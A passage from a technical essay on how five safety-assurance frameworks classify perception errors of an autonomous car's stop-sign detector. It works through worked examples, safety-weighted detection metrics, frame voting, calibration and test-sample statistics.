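For the sign placed 2 metres off, the schemes use different reference values. SR3 compares the reported position with the true one in metres, while the developers' metric compares boxes in the image. If the sign is 40 metres away and the error is along the road, the boxes overlap by about 0.91 and a tester records a correct detection. If the error is sideways, it shifts the box by about 83 pixels, so the boxes do not touch and the tester records a missed sign and a false alarm. The UL 4600 cell is open because the company chooses the rule for what counts as a match, and the usual rule can give either result for an error of the same size.

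The danger also depends on the direction of the error. A car that places the sign 2 metres too close stops slightly early, whereas one that places it 2 metres too far away may stop with its bonnet in the junction. A sideways error may lead the planner to assign the sign to another lane. SR3 doesn't distinguish these directions. In Smith and colleagues' terms, the output has failed in all three cases, but it belongs to a hazard contribution mode only if it also crosses a safety threshold, and nobody has set one. Engineers using EASA's method also cannot grade the effect until they know what it is.

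The two misread speed limits violate no written requirement, because all the requirements in the example concern stop signs. Hawkins mentions that the car has to recognise changes in the speed limit, and Paterson and colleagues name confusion between 30 and 60 mph signs as a failure that may lead to unsafe behaviour. But a team following AMLAS would have to write a requirement for speed limits before it could say what the misreading violates. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), a paper on assurance cases for AI, describes AMLAS as generic because it assumes no specific shortcomings of AI. AMLAS can therefore cover any kind of error, but a team has no category for an error until it thinks of the requirement.

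Smith and colleagues use the label as the reference, so they can classify both misreadings as errors immediately. The 30 read as 60 is also hazardous, since the car drives at twice the limit. The 60 read as 30 is harder to judge. In AMLAS, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is the less serious mistake, but that car is only 10 mph too slow. Here the car is 30 mph too slow, and Hawkins warns that unpredictable behaviour can provoke sudden overtaking and that unexpected stops can lead to rear-end collisions. The misreading would belong to no mode on an empty road, but would probably be EE in fast traffic.

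The UL 4600 entries for both misreadings hold only if the company counts each type of sign separately. A company that tested only whether the detector finds signs of any type would count neither misreading.

### A correct output that makes the car brake

Suppose the car is passing a motorway exit, and a stop sign for exiting vehicles is visible from the main carriageway. The detector labels the sign correctly and places it within 1.2 metres of its true position. The planner then stops the car on the motorway.

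Under Smith and colleagues' scheme, this is a hazard contribution mode because an accurate output led to a hazard. Hawkins names the exit sign as a danger, so his team should have accounted for it, and the mode would be EA. For a team that had never thought of exit signs, the mode would be UA.

In AMLAS, the classification depends on which version of SR2 the team uses. Paterson and colleagues prohibit identifying a stop sign "on the planned route, where no such object exists". The detector reported the sign beside the exit, so it did not break this rule. Hawkins's version can be read as requiring the component to report no stop sign at all where the planned path has none. Correctly reporting the sign beside the exit would then violate SR2, and to satisfy the rule a developer would have to train the detector to ignore real signs.

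Hawkins gives the exit sign as a reason for SR3, since a sign in the wrong position may seem to apply to the wrong vehicles. Accurate positions will often solve the problem, but a sign on the strip of land between the exit and the motorway is close to both roads. Hawkins acknowledges that deciding which signs are relevant also requires understanding road layouts and which way signs face. The detector outputs only boxes and labels, so the planner would need to get that information from another source.

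Under ISO 21448, this omission could be an insufficiency of specification. According to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024), a study of a planning component for cars, such an insufficiency can exist in the system as a whole or in an element that senses, plans or acts. If the missing rule belongs in the planner, the detector has made no AI error. If the detector should have reported which way the sign faces, the insufficiency is in the AI system. The freely available parts of ISO/PAS 8800 do not specify where the insufficiency belongs.

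Engineers using EASA's method would list the sudden stop from the beginning, but they would still have to decide which component caused it. A list of component failures based on precision and recall would omit a correct report. Under UL 4600, the stop would add to the car's total risk without changing either of the detector's error rates.

Whether a correct output can be an ML contribution therefore depends on how each document defines a contribution. Smith and colleagues count any output that leads to a hazard. Under AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800, a team would attribute the stop to the detector only if it should have reported something more or different.

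### Three missed signs with identical outputs

An ordinary miss, a miss in fog and a miss caused by a memory fault may all give the planner the same list, without a stop sign. A false negative rate would include all three. To classify an error under ISO/PAS 8800, the team also has to know its cause, so the table leaves the ISO/PAS 8800 column open for the first five outputs.

In webinar slides on ISO/PAS 8800, Jama Software (2025), which sells requirements-management software, describes a functional insufficiency as a systematic safety-related error of an AI component. The company attributes these errors to problems with data, which Clause 11 addresses, or with design, which Clause 10 addresses. In the use case, the team removed surplus images of speed-limit signs to balance the classes. If the detector now confuses 30 and 60 because it learned from too few of these signs, the cause is the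 data, and the team could put the images back. If it confuses them because resizing makes the digits too blurred to read, the team has to change the design.

Hawkins limits his use case to errors from functional insufficiencies. He assumes other work deals with random hardware failures and with systematic faults in the computer that runs the model. His argument for the detector could therefore be complete within that scope without covering the memory fault. The company still has to combine that argument with the hardware work under ISO 26262 before it can claim that the car stops often enough.

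The memory fault is harder to place in AMLAS. A sign missed in every frame counts against SR1 whatever the cause, because it applies to the component and not only to the trained model. But a test on the car's computer before release would not reveal a bit that flips a year later. A corrupted parameter could count as one of the erroneous model states in the 2021 version's log, but the 2025 version has no such log.

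Judged by its output, the memory fault would belong to the UE mode, since the detector did much better in validation. But the causes Smith and colleagues discuss are mostly problems with data, modelling assumptions, training objectives and validation. They also equate a learning-enabled component with its machine-learning elements, so the memory chip hardly fits their definition. An engineer could use their category for this fault, but their advice about training data and dataset shift would not help.

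Engineers using EASA's method would record the same effect for all three missed signs and add up their probabilities. They would take the probability of the memory fault from the hardware's failure rate and estimate the other two from the model's performance. A company following UL 4600 could also count all three under one hazard, with a separate cause for each. Classifying by effect is therefore compatible with classifying by cause here, if the records keep both.

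### Unexpected, unknown and outside the ODD

The fog is inside the detector's ODD because Hawkins lists four levels of it, from none to high, but it can still be rare in the training data. With four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage, there are 1,728 combinations. Covering every combination for all 43 classes of sign would take at least 74,304 images, but the data set has only about 52,000. Some combinations never occur on the road, and the use case requires only the viable ones. The team also adds artificial images, using simple mathematical models to produce the ones with fog.

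Smith and colleagues would call the miss expected if the team had seen similar misses in validation. If validation contained too little fog to reveal the weakness, the miss would be unexpected. Their example of the UE mode, the pedestrian in dark clothes in poor visibility, resembles the second case. Filling the open cell therefore requires the team's test records.

Hawkins also uses another reference value for fog, since he wants the component to be at least as good as a competent human driver at finding stop signs. However, he compares the model's reported result with the required mean average precision of 0.90, which the chosen model achieves up to a haze level of 0.5. A human driver has no average precision, so applying the human standard would require measuring how many signs drivers miss in the same fog. If drivers miss as many as the detector does, the detector would meet that standard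 even where its mean average precision falls below 0.90.

ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. "Unknown" therefore describes a scenario, while "unexpected" in Smith and colleagues' scheme describes performance and "outside the ODD" describes the conditions of use. In the following hypothetical cases, the car's ODD allows haze up to a level of 0.7 and the detector misses the sign each time.

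| Case | Outside the ODD? | Unknown scenario? | Unexpected performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze at 0.6, after tests showed poor results above 0.5 | No | No | No |
| Haze at 0.9, after the same tests | Yes | No | No |
| Haze at 0.4, with almost no real fog in the validation data | No | No | Yes |
| A half-torn advert hangs over the sign, and nobody had considered this | No | Yes | Yes |

The haze at 0.6 is the most awkward case for a company, because the team knows about the weakness and the car is still allowed to drive in those conditions. The company could limit the ODD to haze of 0.5 or less, if someone can convert that level into metres of visibility and the car can measure visibility. Paterson and colleagues present the haze curve only as an illustration, so these levels don't correspond to fog measured on real roads.

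A monitor that checks whether the car has left its ODD would react only to the haze at 0.9. For the torn advert, the team would need a second way of finding the sign. Treating "unexpected", "unknown" and "outside the ODD" as synonyms would lead a team to expect protection that the monitor doesn't provide.

### Published mappings between the documents

Nobody appears to have published a category-by-category match of all five documents. The closest match between any two is in the pair of texts about this detector. Hawkins derives SR1 to SR3 from the safety of the whole vehicle and refines them into MLR1 and MLR2, and Paterson and colleagues do the same in the first two stages of AMLAS. Both then write data requirements under the headings of relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, and log development decisions. The texts thus match requirements and evidence, but not kinds of error. ISO/PAS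 8800 also calls for a list of known insufficiencies, which has no direct equivalent in the 2025 account of AMLAS.

The close fit is weak evidence that the two documents would agree if independent teams applied them, because Hawkins worked on both. Paterson and colleagues also list a draft of ISO/PAS 8800 among the guidance that AMLAS has supported.

Other sources relate whole documents to each other. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 has a table of five related publications, all published by ISO alone or jointly with its sister organisation IEC. The table includes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 but not AMLAS, UL 4600, EASA's concept paper or the hazard contribution modes.

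*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) keeps the usual division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and assigns the overall safety case to UL 4600. The memory fault and the fog would therefore fall under different standards, and the safety case would cover both. The exit sign fits ISO 21448 quite well, because the detector works as specified and the result is still inadequate.

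Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* that most of the specification's technical content is useful beyond cars. An aviation team using the specification would still have to connect an AI error to a failure condition, because ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle engineers.

Matching the documents by vocabulary would be risky. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that "failure", "error" and "fault" do not have consistent meanings across standards and domains. It adopts definitions from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a vocabulary for systems and software engineering, in which an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. Avižienis and colleagues instead define a fault as the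 cause of an error.

If an annotator forgets to label a snow-covered stop sign, that slip is an error under the 2026 paper's definitions. For Avižienis and colleagues, the slip and the resulting gap in the data are faults, and the error occurs later, when the detector computes a low confidence for a real sign. The two schemes are even harder to reconcile on the flipped memory bit, which is clearly a fault for Avižienis and colleagues but hardly fits the 2026 paper's definition of a fault, because it comes from radiation and involves no mistake in the software.

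## Which distinctions change a safety argument

Engineers using the five schemes would often classify the same stop-sign error differently, and few teams have time to resolve every such difference. One way to decide which distinctions matter is to move a recorded error to the other category and check whether that changes a claim, the evidence for it, the countermeasure or a number in the safety case.

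Some distinctions don't change the safety argument. When a detector misses a stop sign and outputs an empty list, an analyst could call the error an omission or a wrong value. Either way, the car enters the junction without stopping, the team tests the detector on labelled images, and a digital map would help, so the analyst can use either name.

The table gives the results for seven distinctions that do more than this.

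| Distinction | What changes in the safety case | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous or harmless | Claim, evidence, countermeasure and number | All five schemes, in different places |
| Missed or falsely detected | Claim, evidence, countermeasure and number | UL 4600, EASA's metrics, and requirements written under AMLAS |
| Scattered or persistent | Claim, evidence, countermeasure and number | EASA's conditions on image sequences, and examples in AMLAS |
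| Flagged as uncertain or confidently wrong | Countermeasure and number, if the system can respond to the flag | Monitors in AMLAS, EASA's paper and Smith and colleagues |
| Wrong or accurate but dangerous | Claim, evidence and countermeasure | The hazard contribution modes, and validation of requirements in AMLAS |
| Expected or unexpected | Mainly the countermeasure | The hazard contribution modes |
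| Insufficiency or fault | Evidence, and sometimes the countermeasure | ISO/PAS 8800, and EASA's probability calculation |

### Dangerous or harmless

Suppose a detector misses a stop sign on a side road that the car will not take. Once the team reclassifies this error from "dangerous" to "harmless", the error no longer affects the claim about entering junctions, needs no countermeasure and adds nothing to the total risk.

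The National Academies doubt that ordinary accuracy scores predict how safely a car drives, and call general performance metrics "not generally sufficient for evaluating safety". Experimental results are more mixed. If the scores did predict safety, a team could skip sorting errors in this way.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, trained eight kinds of detector that find road users with lidar, a laser scanner. They saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, giving 16 detectors of varying quality. They then ran the same driving software with each detector in a simulator called CARLA, on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. Detectors with higher average precision tended to have fewer collisions, with an absolute correlation of 0.903, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Giving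 nearby objects more weight raised the correlation to 0.955. Two measures of how far detection errors shifted the planned path correlated less strongly with collisions, at 0.770 and 0.653.

Average precision was a good guide to which detectors would lead to fewer crashes. The advantage of distance weighting is less certain. With 16 detectors, a measured correlation of 0.903 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.74 and 0.97, and the detectors are not fully independent because they form eight pairs. Distance weighting also made the score a worse guide to overall driving performance, because it favours cautious cars that complete less of the route. The driving software took lane positions and traffic lights directly from the simulator, so the experiment has little bearing on missed signs.

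*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker result for average precision, which had a correlation of 0.699 with the collision rate in the team's earlier simulations. The nuScenes Detection Score, which also counts errors in position, size, heading and speed, reached 0.806, and the team's own safety score reached 0.925. The safety score penalises a box that doesn't cover the whole object as seen from the car, or that lies farther away than the object. If the near side of a truck is 20 metres away, a box at 22 metres gets a distance score of 20/22, or 0.91, while a box at 18 metres gets the full score of 1. An ordinary measure of position gives both boxes the same 2-metre error.

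Liao and colleagues have some interest in the success of the score they designed, whereas Schreier and colleagues compared scores designed by other people. But Liao and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which they changed a detector's training to give more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. In the simplest version, a point 8 metres away on an object centred at 10 metres gets a weight of 10/8, or 1.25, and a point at 12 metres gets 0.83. When they built this into SparseDrive, a system that learns detection and path planning together, its collision rate fell by nearly 30%.

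A team cannot learn which of its own detector's errors matter from a ranking of detectors, so Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) scored individual errors in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. They ran three detection systems on recorded drives from the public datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and calculated how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

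Many of the remaining errors are probably harmless too. About 90% of the missed cars that counted as critical in nuScenes were outside the detecting car's path, with a median distance of more than 20 metres to the side. The calculation includes any vehicle that could physically reach that path and ignores lanes and road boundaries, so oncoming traffic on the far side of the road can count as critical.

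Researchers have tried for years to build this judgement into scores. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposed measuring how much a detector's errors would change the driving. In scenes where this measure and the standard ones disagreed, people sided with it 79% of the time. Schreier and colleagues later complained that none of the papers proposing such scores had shown that the scores predict driving performance better than average precision does. Their own planner-based measures did not predict it better, but these measured shifts in the planned path, and they did not test the 2020 metric.

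Newer papers score danger in more detail. *EPSM* (2025) weights a missed object by how much the car needed to detect it and how severe a collision would be. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) focuses on people whose movements are hard to predict and comes with a dataset labelled for this purpose. A team that adopts one of these scores would still have to show that the score correlates with collisions for its own car.

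### Missed or falsely detected

A detector can miss a real sign or report one that does not exist. These errors belong to different hazards and need different evidence. Changing the cut-off score to reduce one type of error usually increases the other.

Kaul and colleagues measure them separately. For a missed object, they take the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. For a phantom, they multiply the average braking by the time the phantom lasts, which gives the speed the car would lose for no reason. For an object at a steady speed, the braking needed is

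v² / (2(R − vt))

where v is the speed at which the car approaches the object, R is the distance and t is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a stationary car 40 metres ahead calls for braking at 2.7 metres per second squared. At 20 metres it calls for 6.1, which is just inside their range for emergency braking. A detector that finds the stationary car 20 metres late has therefore turned an ordinary stop into an emergency.

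Measuring misses and phantoms separately can change which detector a team would choose. Among cars in nuScenes, the AB3DMOT system produced 3,252 misses and 36,239 phantoms, counting each tracked object once. BEVFusion, which combines lidar with cameras, produced 3,865 misses and 3,440 phantoms. BEVFusion made far fewer errors in total, 7,305 against 39,491, but it missed 19% more real cars, and the braking demand from its misses added up to 9,766 metres per second squared against 7,550. A team mainly worried about hitting undetected cars might prefer AB3DMOT, or might lower BEVFusion's cut-off and accept more phantoms.

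Phantoms can be a safety hazard as well as a nuisance. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights while other vehicles crossed its path. They ran 8,695 simulations with correct perception and 9,661 in which they altered the information that reached the driving software. Missed vehicles and phantom vehicles both significantly increased the odds of a collision.

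Late information also increased the odds significantly. This supports giving late outputs their own entry, which UL 4600 allows and the hazard contribution modes do not. One of the six alterations, a linear drift in reported positions, reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle without a significant increase in collisions. The smaller distance still matters to a team that has to show a safety margin.

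### Scattered or persistent

Errors that occur at random across a video are much easier to correct than errors that continue for as long as a sign is in view. This distinction has perhaps the largest effect on the numbers, but none of the five schemes gives it its own category.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the correction with a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of frames. The car uses the majority result over several consecutive frames. With five frames and independent errors, the vote is wrong when three, four or five frames are wrong:

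10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

A majority vote over five frames reduces the error rate from 20% to 5.8% if the frames' errors are independent. But if all five frames share the same error, perhaps because the pedestrian's coat matches the wall behind, the vote is wrong as often as a single frame, 20% of the time.

Real detectors are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a detector always fails in 10% of scenes and is wrong in one frame in nine elsewhere. Its overall error rate is again 20%.

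| How the errors fall | One frame | Vote over 5 frames | Vote over 15 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Half of them in scenes where the detector always fails | 20% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Shared by every frame in the vote | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A longer vote removes almost all the scattered errors but cannot help in the 10% of scenes where the detector always fails. It also takes more time, so the car travels further before the vote ends. At 20 frames a second and 50 km/h, it travels about 3.5 metres during a 5-frame vote and about 10 metres during a 15-frame vote. The team needs a different countermeasure for the persistent errors, such as another sensor, a map, or training images of the scenes where the detector fails.

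A detector that misses 5% of frames at random and one that misses one sign in 20 in every frame can both meet the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames. A car travelling at 50 km/h captures about 70 frames as it goes from 80 metres to 31 metres from the sign, the last point at which it can stop. If the misses are random, the chance that the detector misses the sign in all 70 frames is 0.05⁷⁰, which is effectively zero.

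A requirement set per sign would distinguish these two detectors. For example, a team could require that the detector find at least 999 of every 1,000 signs in four consecutive frames before the car is 31 metres away. Schreier and colleagues' system had to track an object for the same number of frames before their planner received it. The test would then have to count signs, so thousands of frames of the same sign would count as only one result.

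Persistence matters for false alarms too. In one scene, Kaul and colleagues found a phantom that would have required gentle braking of 1.46 metres per second squared for 24 frames, or 12 seconds, slowing the car by 17.5 metres per second. Another phantom would have required much harder braking, at 6.4 metres per second squared, but for only three frames, slowing the car by 9.5 metres per second. Across all cars in nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantoms than a third system, CenterPoint, but they lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more total speed loss.

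A persistent error is not always critical. In a drive from Argoverse 2, BEVFusion missed a vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds. The braking needed never exceeded 2.4 metres per second squared, because both vehicles were slowing down and eventually stopped. If the vehicle ahead had already been stationary when the miss began, a miss of the same length would probably have ended in a crash.

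EASA's example requirements for the landing aid limit how errors are distributed over a sequence of images, and Burton's guarantees can limit how many occur in a row. A team using AMLAS would have to write its own limit, because the guidance offers the majority vote without discussing shared errors.

### Flagged as uncertain or confidently wrong

A wrong output is less dangerous if the system can detect that it might be wrong. Suppose two classifiers each misread 20 of 1,000 speed-limit signs. The car treats any reading with a confidence below 0.7 as doubtful and drives at the lowest limit the sign might show. If one classifier had low confidence in 18 of its 20 mistakes and the other in only 4, the rule misses 2 mistakes in one car and 16 in the other. The classifiers are equally accurate, but the number of missed mistakes in the safety case differs by a factor of eight.

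Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence can help monitor it, and Smith and colleagues would use a measure of confidence to decide when to disengage an output. Both suggestions depend on low confidence identifying wrong outputs, and there are several reasons to be cautious about assuming that it does.

A model's confidence may not match how often it is right, so developers calibrate it. The National Academies describe two common methods, Platt scaling and temperature scaling, which need little data because they adjust only one or two numbers. In temperature scaling, developers divide the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Without this step, raw scores of 4 for "stop sign" and 0 for "no sign" give 98% confidence in a stop sign. Dividing the scores by 2 first gives 88%. If the model was right 88% of the time when it reported 98%, the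 new figure is more accurate.

When there are only two labels, calibrating a classifier by temperature scaling does not change how its outputs rank by confidence. A misread sign that was among the most confident outputs stays there, and the car can catch it only by treating nearly every correct reading as doubtful too. The adjustment makes the reported probabilities more accurate on average, but it does not make wrong outputs easier to separate from right ones.

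Calibration also has to match the conditions in which the system works. The National Academies say that developers can keep adjusting it during operation if the right answers become available. A car's prediction of a cyclist's path can be checked within seconds, but a misread sign may never be detected unless a map or another sensor contradicts the reading. For more complicated outputs, such as the surface of a tumour, the National Academies say that calibration is still ad hoc, and they list the lack of a general method as a research gap.

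Another approach is to output a set of labels that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 99%. This suits speed-limit signs, because a car that receives "30 or 60" can drive at 30. But the 99% is an average over all signs. If 2% of signs are in fog, the set could leave out the right label for one in five of them and still reach 99% overall, as long as it contained the right label for 99.4% of the other signs.

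Missed signs are harder still, because a detector that draws no box gives the car no score to examine. The team could lower the cut-off to keep weak candidates, but the same score can mean different things in different detectors. Kaul and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.1 for all three of their systems and acknowledge that the balance of misses and phantoms differed because the detectors' scores are calibrated differently. A team that replaces its detector therefore has to test its confidence rule again.

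### Wrong or accurate but dangerous

Reclassifying the output for the exit-lane stop sign from "wrong" to "accurate" means fixing the requirement or the planner rather than the model. It also casts doubt on the claim that the requirements are right, rather than on the claim that the model meets them.

Ordinary testing gives no evidence about the second claim, and neither do most of the safety-weighted scores. Kaul and colleagues calculate braking effort only for frames in which the detector missed something or reported a phantom. Liao and colleagues compare each predicted box with a labelled one. A car that accurately follows old lane markings would do well on such a score if the labels counted the old lines as valid. Nascimento and colleagues' simulations also begin with a departure from the true scene.

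These scores help with outputs that are dangerous even though they lie within a tolerance. Two boxes can overlap a truck equally well while one places it farther away, and Liao and colleagues' score gives that box a lower mark. But someone must first notice that distance errors are worse in one direction. To find a missing rule about exit lanes, the team needs simulation or road tests of the whole car, or a reviewer who asks whether a rule is missing. The argument pattern for accurate outputs in Smith and colleagues' paper prompts reviewers to ask this.

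### Expected or unexpected

The distinction between expected and unexpected errors matters less for an individual error than its place in the hazard contribution modes suggests. Once a team has recorded an error, it usually responds the same way whether or not anyone predicted it. The team adds similar cases to the data, tests the repair and considers a monitor. Moving the error from "unexpected" to "expected" doesn't change any claim about the car or the error's contribution to the risk.

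The distinction matters more for errors that have not happened yet. Smith and colleagues argue that a team can prevent problems it knows about but needs run-time protection against those it doesn't. As evidence, a safety case could include the rate at which new kinds of dangerous error still appear. If none appear in 3,000 hours of trial driving, the team can be 95% confident that they occur less than about once in 1,000 hours, provided the trial conditions match those of later use.

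Evidence about how systems cope with unexpected conditions is scarce. The National Academies distinguish reliability in expected conditions, robustness to slight departures from them, and resilience, the ability to perform or recover in unexpected conditions. They report that machine-learning researchers have concentrated on reliability, started to work on robustness, and largely not addressed resilience.

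### Insufficiency or fault

Nascimento and colleagues deliberately ignore why perception went wrong. They alter the list of objects that reaches the driving software, and the simulated car responds to the altered list. For a claim about collisions, then, it doesn't matter whether a missed sign came from a damaged memory chip or from too few training images.

The cause of an error affects which countermeasure works. Suppose a computer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a random hardware fault in any hour. If a car carries two such computers and their faults are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if both run the same model and it misses signs against a low sun, they miss the same signs, so the second computer doesn't protect against that error.

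The second computer also wouldn't help with a program that swaps the width and height of each image, because the program would do so on both computers. ISO/PAS 8800 classes this as a systematic fault and the low-sun weakness as an output insufficiency, but duplicating the hardware corrects neither. When deciding whether to add a second computer, the team needs to distinguish random hardware faults from everything else.

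Classifying an error as a systematic fault rather than an insufficiency mainly changes the evidence that the safety argument needs. A mislabelled training set could count as either, but a team that both corrects the labels and measures the result would not need to decide which.

### What finer categories cost

Each error category that needs its own rate also needs its own evidence. The limit of about 3/n for the landing aid's failure-free tests applies to signs too. This limit is the miss rate p at which the chance of finding no misses among n independent signs, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%. After 3,000 signs without a miss, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1%.

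Suppose the team now wants a separate claim for each of ten conditions, such as fog, snow and low sun, and has 300 signs for each. The same error-free test then supports only a claim of an error rate below 1% for each condition. If the team wants 95% confidence that all ten claims are true together, the limit rises to about 1.8%. To claim a rate below 0.1% for each condition, it would have to test 30,000 signs in total, or about 53,000 for the same confidence in all ten claims together.

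This is a reason to keep the list of conditions short, but the overall miss rate still can't replace separate claims for each condition. If a tenth of the test signs are in fog, the detector could miss 1% of those and none of the others, and the overall rate would still be 0.1%. Separate claims show that the team never had evidence for a 0.1% miss rate in fog.

Dividing errors by kind requires much less testing than dividing tests by condition, because each of the 3,000 signs can reveal a persistent miss, a misplaced box or a confident misreading. If none of these occurs, the 0.1% limit applies to each kind and to all of them together.

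When a test finds errors, adding up separate limits for each kind of error weakens the safety claim. With 12 errors in 3,000 signs, the team can be 95% confident that the total error rate is below about 0.65%. If there are six kinds of error with two examples each, the limit for each kind is about 0.21%, and the six limits add up to about 1.26%, nearly twice the limit from counting all errors together. The team can avoid this by using the kinds to choose repairs and the total to support the claim.

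Serious events are often too rare to divide into categories. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares five versions of a perception system that differ in how they apply the same detector to a camera image, each in 465 simulated drives. Depending on the version, 2 to 8 drives ended in a collision that braking could have prevented. Even the gap between 2 and 8 is weak evidence of a difference, because if two versions were equally safe, 10 collisions would split at least this unevenly in about one in nine comparisons. The paper therefore claims only to describe braking behaviour, not driving safety. Dividing the eight collisions into the seven pairs of categories above would have left a handful of events or none in most cells.

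Perception errors may also be the wrong errors to focus on. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models junctions and finds that the failure rate of the driving software had a dominant effect on safety, while the other parameters hardly mattered. This is because perception failures were rare in the model. Suppose the software mishandles one in 100,000 hazards that the car has detected correctly, and one in 100 that it has missed. If the car misses one hazard in 10,000, misses account for about 9% of the mishandled hazards. If it misses 1.4%, like the detector that struggled with low sun, they account for over 90%. A team should therefore compare its perception and software failure rates before it refines its categories of perception error.

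### When analysts disagree

A distinction can pass the weight test and still be of little use if two competent people apply it differently. Suppose two analysts sort the same 100 dangerous errors. They agree that 70 were expected and 10 were unexpected, but each also classifies as unexpected 10 errors that the other classifies as expected. Both report 20 unexpected errors, but only 10 of those errors are the same.

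The two raters agree on 80% of the errors, but each puts 80% of the errors under "expected", so they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A team can run this check on a sample of its own error records before it uses a category in the safety case.

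The eye specialists who disagreed about labels were looking at the same picture, but an analyst deciding whether an error was expected may have only some of the project's records.

Kaul and colleagues compare two computer programs that separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. The first counts an object as a possible threat if any plausible acceleration could bring it and the car together within five seconds. The second predicts a single path for each vehicle and checks whether the paths overlap. Given the same nuScenes errors from the same three systems, the first program classified 2,946 misses and 12,562 phantom detections as critical, while the second classified 47 and 99.

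Neither count is accurate, because the broad check includes vehicles on the other side of the road and the narrow one can miss a collision after a later change of direction. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find errors worth examining, not to certify a car, and suggest adding a map so that the program can account for lanes. A safety case that reports how many errors were dangerous should therefore state which check produced the number.

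The definition of an error has the same problem. Kaul and colleagues count an object as missed if the detector places its centre more than 2 metres from the true position. A car placed 2.1 metres out therefore counts as a miss and may get a high score for braking demand, although a real planner could probably cope with the error. Two analysts who follow this rule will still agree that the detector missed the car.
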